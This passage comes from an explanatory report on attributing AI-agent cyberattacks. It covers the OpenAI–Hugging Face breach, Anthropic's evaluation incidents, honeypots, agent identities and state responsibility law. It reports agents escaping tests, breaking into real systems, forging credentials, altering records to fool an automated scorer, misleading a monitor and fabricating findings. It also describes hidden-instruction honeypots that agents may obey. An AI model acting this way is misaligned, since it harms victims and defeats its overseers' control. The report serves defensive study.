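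The software around the model is usually easier to identify than the model itself, because it tends to leave files, default names and a characteristic command format. A model leaves only its choices and wording, and many models write similar code. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it reported that the attacker's software seemed to be built on a security research tool, but it could not tell whether the model was open-weight or a hosted one that someone had jailbroken.

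Identifying the software used in an attack narrows the list of suspects only slightly, because so many attackers use the same tools. The GTG-1002 operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, which anyone can download for free, and connected them with their own software.

Knowing the model helps in a different way, by telling investigators which provider to ask, if there is one.

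Attackers can make what a provider sees less useful by dividing the work. The GTG-1002 operators broke their attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Other attackers spread the work across several providers. In February 2026 researchers discovered that intruders had used both Claude and OpenAI's models to compromise Mexican government bodies and water utilities. Each provider then has only part of the record, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that no single observer may have enough to recognise the attack. They propose an international exchange where model providers and cloud hosts would share what they observe.

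### How OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best public test of the third step, matching one party's records to another's. OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's production systems through a third party's server.

Hugging Face got its most useful evidence from that server, where it retrieved some of the agents' logs while fighting the intrusion. It then compared them with its own platform's logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting timeline, which groups the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. These are only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

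The connection traced back to a server at Modal, a cloud company, where a customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet. Modal could have identified that customer from its records, but the customer had nothing to do with the attack.

Much of the recovered material was encrypted. According to Forlini, the hosted models that refused much of the analysis were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took over and deciphered most of the agents' coded commands. Hugging Face ran it in-house, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A hospital or town council would probably have had neither the hardware nor the staff to do this, and its investigation might have stopped when the hosted models refused. OpenAI (2026) has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access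 to its models for security work, though such vetting is most useful before an attack.

On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but could not name the attacker. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions in its research systems. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another outside service.

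On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, which is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

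This is strong evidence because someone trying to frame OpenAI would have had to plant the same stolen credentials both in Hugging Face's records and in files that OpenAI's own agents had saved. That would be far harder than planting the name of an OpenAI server, which anyone could do.

But the match depended heavily on luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July, the company might have learned of its role much later. It had missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

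The match also depended on OpenAI's willingness to come forward. Schneier, who has long written about computer security, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Nothing in Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure ruled out a Chinese operator. A foreign company under orders to keep quiet would not have called on 20 July, and Hugging Face would have had only a bystander's server and a hostname that might have been planted.

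The admission left open how the attackers got in, how many there were and what they wanted. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the two companies at first described materially different ways in. The companies also had different views of the attacker. Hugging Face's timeline describes one agent that wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that about 700 agents had taken part and that they could already produce answers to the test. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers as honest work (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarises these findings). Hugging Face had therefore misjudged both the number of attackers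 and their motive, despite having unusually good forensic evidence.

### When a provider names a state

In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic had the attackers' accounts and prompts from the start and had to identify the victims from them. After detecting the activity in mid-September 2025, it spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets.

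Anthropic claims in its report that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and, separately, that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The published evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Besides the request rates, Anthropic gives timings for two stages of the operation. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. Humans accounted for at most a seventh of the time in each stage, which roughly matches Anthropic's estimate that they contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort.

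The exact percentage is less reliable because Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. The operators presumably spent a good deal of time building their software and choosing targets elsewhere, and Anthropic believes they later handed over access to other teams. The high request rates show that nobody was typing each command, but they don't measure how much planning people did that Anthropic couldn't see.

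Anthropic published almost no evidence for the second claim. Its report names no victims and includes no network addresses or code samples that other defenders could look for in their own logs. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic linked the group to China. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* treats the campaign as an important development but notes that its impact is unknown. Anthropic shared more with the authorities and may have had good reasons to withhold details from the public, such as protecting the victims or its detection methods, but outsiders still have to take the identification on trust.

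Anthropic (2026) gave a little more evidence in a later case. Its September 2026 threat report described an actor it calls GTG-20006, which attacked military intelligence targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect with Russian intelligence, and that one operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". The reference to earlier reporting is the most useful part because other researchers can compare the two sets of findings, whereas a language and a nickname are easy to fake.

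Even a provider with complete records may be able to identify only the account an attacker used. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, one attacker in Anthropic's recent cases was a hacktivist using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. In a case like that, the account records lead to the customer whose keys were stolen. The illegal resellers that the NCSC has described cause the same difficulty.

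### When the operator searches its own logs

In Anthropic's other case, the company was both provider and operator. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review of 141,006 test runs began on 23 July and had found intrusions at three organisations by the next day. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, though it could reach only two at first. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

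The operator took about a day to attribute the incidents to its AI system. Two of the victims had not started trying to trace them, and it is doubtful that they would have got far. In one of the three incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Investigators there could have traced the package to a PyPI account that Claude had registered with a free email address, but Anthropic's description does not suggest that the account would have led them to Anthropic.

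The operator's search was incomplete too. The AI agents it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth intrusion. It dated from January 2026, three months before the earliest previously known. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

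Both companies had the evidence in their logs for days or months before anyone looked at it. So a company that logs everything may still deny in good faith an attack that its own agents carried out. When a victim or a government asks an AI company whether its systems were involved, a quick denial is weak evidence unless the company explains which records it searched and how.

### Honeypots for agents

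Unlike most proposals for making attribution easier, honeypots don't need the operator's help. A honeypot is a decoy system that its owner watches to see who breaks in. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building some specifically to attract autonomous agents, partly because defenders know little about how malicious agents behave outside the laboratory.

An agent honeypot has to tell agents from people and scripts. One method is to hide an instruction in text that the intruder will read, such as a welcome message asking the reader to run a particular harmless command. A script ignores the message and a human finds it suspicious, but a language model may obey. Another method is to ask an unexpected question and time the answer. A sensible answer within a second or two rules out both a script and a person. Attackers can filter out such instructions or add delays, so the tests need regular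 updating.

The rate of false alarms depends on where the decoy is. Nobody has a reason to touch a decoy inside a company's network, so nearly every visit deserves attention. The exceptions are mistakes by staff and visits from the company's own scanners and agents. On the open internet, automated programs probe every address constantly. As an invented example, suppose a public decoy receives a million visits a month, of which 20 come from AI agents, and its test detects 90 percent of agents but wrongly flags one in every thousand other visitors. It will flag 18 agents and about 1,000 others, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms will be real.

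A second test helps greatly if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it is equally accurate, both tests would flag the same 16 or so agents and only one other visitor. In practice the errors will overlap. For example, a human intruder who pastes the decoy's messages into a chatbot and copies back its answers might pass for an agent on both tests.

More convincing decoys cost more. A fake login page on a rented server costs little more than the rent. A decoy that keeps a capable agent engaged has to resemble a working organisation, with believable files, accounts and traffic, and someone has to maintain it. Tying up an agent this way also costs the agent's operator little, judging by how cheap the runs against AISI's simulated network were. The main reason to run honeypots is therefore what defenders learn from them. The cheapest way to start is probably for people who already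 run honeypots to begin collecting data on agents, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend.

A honeypot can show that an agent is at work and perhaps which software and model it uses. A careless agent may also reveal part of its instructions. The honeypot usually won't reveal the operator, but its owner can plant a fake password that exists nowhere else. If that password later turns up in an attack on a bank, or in files on a computer the police have seized from a suspect, it links the attack or the suspect to the intrusion into the honeypot. Shared credentials connected OpenAI to Hugging Face in the same way, although nobody had planned it.

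### Agent identities, signed logs and checks on customers

An agent identity is a credential that an AI agent presents when it connects to another system. The issuer, perhaps a provider or the company running the agent, gives the agent a secret cryptographic key. The agent signs its requests with this key, and the receiving system checks the signature with a matching public key. A power company could then record which agent did what, and ask the issuer who runs it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or encourage such identities for access to critical infrastructure, and to agree on common standards before incompatible commercial ones become established.

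A hostile operator will not attach an identifier to its agent. Identifiers could still help, because a power company that knows all its legitimate agents can block or closely watch the rest. This works only if an agent can't pass as a human user or an ordinary program, so the company would also have to check those more strictly.

Someone who steals the key used to sign agent identities can also forge them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents stole a signing key and used it to forge an administrator's credentials, which OpenAI's own software accepted as genuine. They also forged a credential with signing material from Hugging Face. If those had been agent identities, the victim's logs would have contained a valid signature that identified the wrong party. Investigators would tend to believe that signature, so it would be worse than having none.

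Identities look most useful for stray agents whose operators have nothing to hide. If every connection leaving OpenAI's test environment had carried a mark that the agents could not remove, Hugging Face might have known on the first day to contact OpenAI. But the agents left by a route that OpenAI did not know existed, so the marking would have had to cover unknown routes too, which seems difficult.

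Signed action logs are used at a later stage, when an operator has to show what its agents did. In a typical design, each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the previous entry, and the system signs each new entry. If anyone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If the operator regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body, it can't later rewrite the whole log without being detected.

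The machine that signs the log must be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI's agents made serious efforts to change the records of their own actions, mainly to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But a signature proves only that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. An operator planning an attack could run the agent on a separate machine that keeps no log and offer inspectors a perfect record of everything else.

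Companies that rent out computing power can check who their customers are, and these checks depend less on the operator's honesty because the seller keeps the records. An attacker who needs many AI chips for a month would have to show identification and pay from an account that police could trace. Front companies, resellers and stolen accounts weaken these checks, and a state with its own data centres can avoid them. The checks would also miss small open-weight models that run on ordinary hardware. In the Hugging Face case, even perfect records at Modal would have identified the bystander whose application the agents had taken over.

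Honeypots and customer checks are therefore more promising when an operator refuses to cooperate, though neither would reliably identify the operator. If the operator also runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, investigators can rely only on its mistakes and on what intelligence services find. Governments often can't publish those intelligence findings to convince others.

The exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose would help most when the relevant company is willing to cooperate but doesn't know it is involved. Hugging Face could have posted the hostname and the outside account it had found, and OpenAI could have checked them automatically. This might have saved several days.

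### False flags and false signals from machines

In a false-flag attack, the attacker plants clues that point to someone else. This once took people who knew the language, tools and habits of the group they were imitating. A capable AI agent could presumably learn much of this from published threat reports. It could write its code comments in Russian, work Moscow office hours, use the tools of a known Russian group, and keep this up for months without forgetting.

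Investigators should therefore give most weight to clues that are hard to fake, such as a chain of payments stretching back years or a private record that matches one held by somebody else. Language, working hours, nicknames and choice of tools are now easy to fake. The choice of targets falls in between, because an operator wanting to pass for Russian intelligence can attack Ukrainian ministries but has to put real effort into targets it may not care about.

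Agents also produce false signals that nobody intended. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. It also documented the whole attack in detail as it went. Investigators who seized those notes would have to check each claim against the victims' own logs, because the notes would contain errors and believing all of them would lead investigators to overestimate the damage.

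An agent's stated reasons need the same caution. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real organisations because they believed they were inside a simulation, as the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had taken the run behind the PyPI package, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, restarted it from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which accepted that the surroundings were simulated and would have missed the incident.

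To find out whether anyone ordered an attack, investigators need the operator's instructions more than the agent's explanations. Those instructions are not always public, even when the operator cooperates. Forlini notes that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The independent reviewers saw about 1,300 transcripts, so a hidden order to attack Hugging Face is very unlikely, but other outsiders can't check this.

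A hostile operator could exploit the same gap. A state that had ordered an attack might claim that a test agent had escaped, and publish thousands of pages of transcripts to support the story. Language models can easily write such transcripts, including the agent's reasoning and mistakes. The transcripts would be much easier to believe if an outside body had received the log's fingerprints during the attack.

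## Deciding whether a state is responsible, and how sure to be

Even if investigators identify who ran an attacking agent, the victim's government has to decide whether another state is responsible for the attack. That depends on the operator's legal ties to the state. The government also has to decide whether its evidence is good enough for the response it is considering, and international law gives much less guidance on that.

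### What ties an operator to a state

Most governments start from the articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that the rules on attribution reflect customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Two of the four researchers work at Chinese universities and two at European ones, and they record where they disagree. Australia and Brazil have said that the ordinary rules cover cyber operations, according to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

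Under the Articles, a state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. The table shows the main ways to attribute an act to a state and what happens if an agent does more than its operator asked.

| Tie to the state | What the accuser has to show | If the agent exceeded its orders |
|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | An army, an intelligence agency or another state body ran the agent, or a group that depends completely on the state did | Still the state's act, under Article 7 |
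| Public authority (Article 5) | The state's law gave a company governmental powers, and the company was using them | Still the state's act, under Article 7 |
| Instructions (Article 8) | The state told a private operator to carry out this operation | Generally not the state's act |
| Direction or control (Article 8) | The state directed or controlled this operation | The state's act as long as the operation stayed under its control |
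| Adoption (Article 11) | The state later accepted the act as its own | The state answers for as much as it accepted |

Suppose a military cyber unit sends an AI agent into a foreign airport's network to copy passenger lists, and the agent shuts down air traffic control. The unit's government says it ordered only the copying. Article 7 rules out that defence when a person carried out the act. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a military officer uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without permission, and this still counts as the state's act.

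The state is probably responsible for the shutdown even though Article 7 refers to organs, persons and entities, and software is arguably none of these. If the agent is a tool, its actions are the unit's own conduct, just as a missile strike is the army's conduct even if the missile goes off course. If a court treated the agent like a subordinate, Article 7 would apply.

The government would do better to argue that it breached no obligation or that it has an excuse. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to comply. But the excuse fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state accepted the risk. After the summer of 2026, a government would find it hard to argue that a straying agent was unforeseen.

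Responsibility can also begin before anyone uses the agent. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state may be responsible if it develops or buys an AI system without making sure that the system complies with international law. The airport's government could therefore object to careless testing even if it accepts that nobody intended the shutdown.

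### Companies that attack on a government's behalf

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, sets up a programme that allows vetted US companies to break into and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

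The memorandum makes it hard for the United States to disown these companies, because it requires them to act only on the federal government's behalf and under its supervision. This requirement seems to have a domestic purpose, since US law makes hacking a crime but exempts authorised government operations. The same wording would help a foreign government argue that the companies use public authority under Article 5. Chen and colleagues accept that a state can confer such authority by contract, for example by hiring private security firms for national cyber defence.

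The choice between Article 5 and Article 8 matters if a company's agent exceeds its instructions. Under Article 5, the United States would be responsible for the unauthorized act too. Under Article 8, if the company were only following instructions, the United States could argue that the act went beyond them, although the written approvals and federal supervision would support a finding that the United States controlled the operation.

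Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. A company that finds it has exceeded its approved limits must stop, restrict the use of what it collected and notify the programme, which notifies the Department of Justice. The memorandum's examples of exceeding the limits all involve American people or systems. An agent that strayed into a French hospital's systems would presumably exceed them too, but the memorandum does not require anyone to notify France.

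The article recommends tamper-proof logs, a built-in way to shut agents down and a narrower set of targets for AI operations. Good logs would not remove US responsibility under Article 7, but they could help convince France that the hospital was not the target if the United States was willing to share them.

### Effective control and overall control

Many states have loose ties to the hackers they support. Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a private group for the group's acts to count as the state's own.

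In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including its support for the contras.

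In the *Tadić* appeal of 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard for organised armed groups, requiring proof only that the state had "overall control" of the group, not that it ran each operation. A state has overall control if it finances or equips the group and also helps to plan and supervise its military activity.

In 2007 the International Court of Justice applied the effective control test to the genocide that Bosnian Serb forces committed at Srebrenica, and decided that the killings were not attributable to the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Cassese, a judge in the *Tadić* appeal, explains that the court declined to use the overall control test partly because the *Tadić* tribunal had devised it for a different question, whether an armed conflict was international. The court also thought overall control would stretch state responsibility too far.

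Chen and colleagues regard effective control as the current legal test. It requires the state to control the specific operation from start to finish, including having the power to make it fail. They report an argument that overall control suits cyber operations better because states often work through deniable groups. They accept that overall control could become a special rule for cyberspace, but think it is too early to say that it has.

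Suppose an intelligence service gives a hacking group money and computing power, and the two agree on which industries to attack. The group's agents then shut down a steelworks. If the group is well organised, this might count as the state's act under the overall control test. Under the effective control test, it would count only if the service also controlled the attack on the steelworks.

AI agents make both tests harder to apply. One hacker with a thousand agents may do the work of a large group, but is not an organised group of people. Even supporters of overall control keep the stricter test for individuals, so that hacker's sponsor would be harder to hold responsible. The effective control test may also reward carelessness. A sponsor that can switch off a private operator's agent can make the operation fail, which counts towards control. If the sponsor instead steps back once the operator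 has launched the agent, it has less control and therefore less responsibility, but it can't stop an accident.

Sheltering hackers, giving them money or tools, or tolerating what they do is not enough to attribute their attacks to a state under Article 8. Chatham House (2026) also describes important limits on how far international law can restrain or punish hackers who act as proxies for states. The victim's government may be able to complain about the support itself, but it can't treat every resulting attack as the sponsor's own.

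### When a company's agent escapes

If a company loses control of an agent during a test and the agent attacks a foreign bank, the attack is not a state's act, even if the company also works for the government, because no state ordered or controlled it. Just Security notes that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make their AI available on classified systems. Article 5 would cover what such a company does when it exercises public authority, but not an accident in its commercial research, though a rival government may find that distinction hard to believe.

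The company's government can still become responsible for the attack by adopting it afterwards. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 as Iran's act, but it did treat the occupation as Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and the Iranian authorities had decided to continue it. Under Article 11, a state must clearly accept the conduct as its own, so a minister merely saying that the bank deserved the attack would not be enough.

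Chen and colleagues mention a suggestion that a state could adopt a private operation as its own by using its cyber capabilities to protect the operation from attempts to stop it. On that view, a government would be taking a serious legal risk if it kept an escaped agent running because the files the agent had stolen were useful. The safest course is to have the company stop the agent and tell the victim.

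### The duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

A victim may not have to prove who ordered an attack. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps against activity on its territory that harms other states. A state that fails is responsible for that failure, whoever carried out the attack.

In the classic case, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

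States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but listed this among voluntary norms. Germany and the Netherlands regard due diligence as binding law. Britain and Israel have said that state practice does not yet support a binding rule for cyberspace, and New Zealand said it was "not yet convinced". One worry is that the duty would force governments to monitor all the traffic on their networks. Supporters answer that it requires only reasonable steps against harm the state knows about.

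The European contributors to the 2025 report believe that a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that starts in its territory or passes through it. Their Chinese colleagues stress another statement by the UN experts, that an attack may not be attributable to a country just because it originated there. These positions are compatible, because a server's location is weak evidence of who ordered the attack but may be enough to show who can switch the server off.

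Due diligence is especially useful against AI agents, because the operator's instructions are the hardest thing for a victim to obtain. The victim can make sure the government of the country where the server is located knows about the attack by sending it the server's address and the relevant logs. That government could then have the server disconnected, or require the model's provider to suspend an account. If it does nothing, the victim can complain about its inaction without identifying the operator.

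The duty of due diligence is most useful against long campaigns and repeated attacks from the same place. It is much less useful against a fast attack, because an agent that breaks in and copies everything within three hours would finish before most foreign ministries could answer a message. A state also could not recall copies of an open-weight model running abroad.

### How sure a government has to be

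Courts use several standards of proof. Prima facie evidence is enough to support a claim unless the other side rebuts it. A preponderance of the evidence means the claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable, and proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no other rational explanation. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges such as genocide.

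Governments usually respond to an attack long before a court hears the case, if one ever does. The European authors say that international law sets no standard of evidence for governments, but that one that responds against the wrong state may itself break the law. The Chinese authors think that governments must meet some threshold before they use countermeasures or self-defence, though they are unsure whether anyone can define it. Germany asks for a "sufficient level of confidence", and Estonia for reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution is no excuse for lowering the standard.

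Some writers want to reverse the burden of proof, so that the state an attack came from would have to prove its innocence. They argue that this state has better access to the records. Chen and colleagues find no such rule in current law, and AI agents are a good reason not to introduce one. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed for a time to notice attacks by their own agents, so a government can hardly prove that nobody in its territory ran an agent that carried out an attack.

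The prevailing view among lawyers is that a more severe response requires stronger proof. The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide for cyber operations, instead links the required confidence to the gravity of the original breach. The two approaches give different answers when a state responds mildly to a grave attack. A government that only wants to question a rival about a blackout should not need as much proof as it would to retaliate.

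Intelligence agencies already grade their judgements by probability and confidence, which newspapers often confuse. Probability is how likely a claim is to be true. US agencies' common writing standard uses "likely" for 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" for 95 to 99 percent. Confidence is how good the basis for the judgement is. An agency could put the probability of a state attack at 70 percent with low confidence because it relies on one informant and expects the figure to change. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state group had misused Claude, but it didn't give a probability.

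Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution reduces uncertainty by degrees, rather than simply succeeding or failing. Technical staff first work out how the attack happened. Analysts then combine this with other information to understand what the attack was and what kind of attacker could have carried it out. Senior officials consider who was responsible and why. The last stage is deciding what to communicate. People at each stage should question the others, since technical details may rule out an attractive political theory, and a political motive may help explain those details.

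The quality of an attribution depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and how much their leaders care about the result. Rid and Buchanan wrote about human attackers, and AI agents add a difficulty at the senior level, where the question is why an attack happened. Answering that normally means working out what somebody wanted, but it is possible that nobody wanted an attack carried out by a stray agent.

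### A port shutdown in numbers

In a fictional case with invented numbers, an AI agent disables the cranes at a large container port, and the traffic comes from servers in a rival state. Before examining the new evidence, analysts think there is a 0.5 probability that the rival state ordered the attack, 0.3 that criminals did it and 0.2 that a company in the rival state lost control of an agent during a test. These initial probabilities are called priors.

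Investigators then discover that the agent searched every machine for a file called "flag". Tests of hacking ability often hide such a file and ask the agent to retrieve it. The analysts estimate that the probability of seeing this search is 0.6 if the attack was a company's accident, 0.1 if a state was responsible and 0.1 if criminals were. The last two aren't lower because a state or criminals might use a carelessly adapted testing tool or plant a false clue.

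The analysts update each prior by multiplying it by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then dividing by the sum of these products, which is 0.20.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Criminals | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Company's accident | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

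The rival state was the leading suspect, but an accident is now more than twice as likely. This result depends heavily on how likely the analysts think the rival is to plant the clue. If they raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability that the rival is guilty stays at 0.5, so the clue is not evidence either way. If they raise it to 0.6, the probability of guilt rises to about 0.67. A clue that anyone can fake should therefore change their estimate very little.

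The government now has to decide whether 0.25 is enough to act on. Let *p* be the probability that the rival state is guilty. Let *B* be the benefit of responding if it is guilty, such as deterring another attack, and *C* the cost of responding if it is innocent, such as retaliation by a state that did nothing. Both compare responding with not responding. On average, the response gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worth making only if

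*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If hitting an innocent state would do nine times as much harm as hitting the guilty one would do good, then *C* = 9 and *B* = 1. The threshold is 9/10, so the government should be more than 90 percent sure before it retaliates. If it were only 25 percent sure, the expected benefit of retaliating would be 0.25 and the expected harm 6.75.

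A confidential question to the rival government has a much lower threshold. If asking would gain the government 0.4 when the rival is guilty and lose it 0.1 through embarrassment when the rival is innocent, the threshold is 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent, and the government should ask. This calculation puts numbers on the lawyers' sliding scale. When a mistaken response would lose as much as a correct one would gain, the threshold is 50 percent, the same as a preponderance of the evidence.

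The government could also demand that the rival disconnect the servers. Under all three explanations, the attack came from the rival's territory, so to make this demand the government needs good evidence of where the servers are but not of who gave the order. The duty of due diligence gives the demand a legal basis, at least for states that accept that duty.

To justify retaliation, the government would need a lot more evidence. At 25 percent the odds of guilt are 1 to 3, and at 90 percent they are 9 to 1, so the new evidence would have to be 27 times as likely if the state is guilty as if it is innocent. Three independent clues, each three times as likely if the state is guilty, would be enough to reach the threshold. But if all three come from the same log, they may be worth little more than one clue, and one clue would raise the probability only to 50 percent. AI tools that turn one log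 into dozens of findings make it easier to mistake related clues for independent ones. Chen and colleagues warn that investigators also have to be able to explain and verify what such tools produce.

The result also depends on the priors. An official who distrusted the rival might have started at 0.8 for the state, 0.12 for criminals and 0.08 for an accident. The same evidence would lower the probability of state responsibility to about 57 percent, still far below the threshold for retaliation. In a real crisis, nobody would know the costs and benefits precisely, and officials might choose numbers that support what they already want to do, but writing the numbers down lets colleagues see which assumption they disagree about.

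The White House memorandum on the US programme for private cyber operations tells officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction, unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A group that analysts thought 40 percent likely to be a foreign intelligence unit could therefore still count as criminal. If attacking a state unit by mistake would do three times as much harm as disrupting a real gang would do good, the decision rule requires more than 75 percent certainty that the group is criminal, and these analysts would have only 60 percent. The default therefore makes a mistaken attack on another state more likely, although the directors can still refuse such an operation and the programme's procedures must include consultation with the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies.

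### Naming a state in public

A government that is fairly sure who attacked it may still gain little by saying so. Naming a state can warn other victims and win allies' support for a response, but it can also reveal how the government identified the attacker, and an accusation is embarrassing to withdraw. In the port example, a minister who named the rival on the first morning would soon have been defending a claim with a 25 percent chance of being true.

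Chen and colleagues found no state that says international law requires governments to publish their evidence. Russia has said that governments should not publicly blame a state without supplying technical evidence. Germany thinks that explaining the allegations makes a decision more legitimate, but does not treat this as a duty. The Chinese authors worry that undisclosed evidence makes false accusations more likely and could lead to unjustified retaliation. They add that a false accusation alone may damage the accuser's reputation without breaking international law.

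Governments can sometimes publish their evidence. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the attack on Sony Pictures and the WannaCry malware. The 179-page complaint traced email and social media accounts that connected several operations, so outside researchers could examine the reasoning. For an AI attack, a government might publish account records and parts of the operator's prompts, if the provider agrees and the prompts don't need to stay secret.

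A government can also make a less specific claim. In August 2026 Taiwan reported an AI-assisted attack on its government systems. Just Security describes the suspected attackers as "China-linked entities", which could mean an intelligence service or a private group loosely tied to an intelligence service. Such wording is honest if the evidence supports nothing more specific, but readers may take it as an accusation against the Chinese state.

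A government may get its evidence by hacking the suspect. The Chinese authors would not allow a government to base a public accusation on illegally obtained evidence. The European authors think the government would be responsible for collecting it illegally but could still rely on it. The Corfu Channel case gives the European view some support. Britain swept mines from Albanian waters without permission, and the court condemned the operation but used the evidence from it.

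### Independent attribution bodies

An outside body might make findings that other countries could trust. *Stateless Attribution* (RAND, 2017) proposed a global consortium of technical experts, academics and companies, with no formal representation for governments and no power to punish anyone. It would investigate major cyber incidents with the victims' cooperation, publish its methods and findings for others to check, and develop common standards for expressing confidence.

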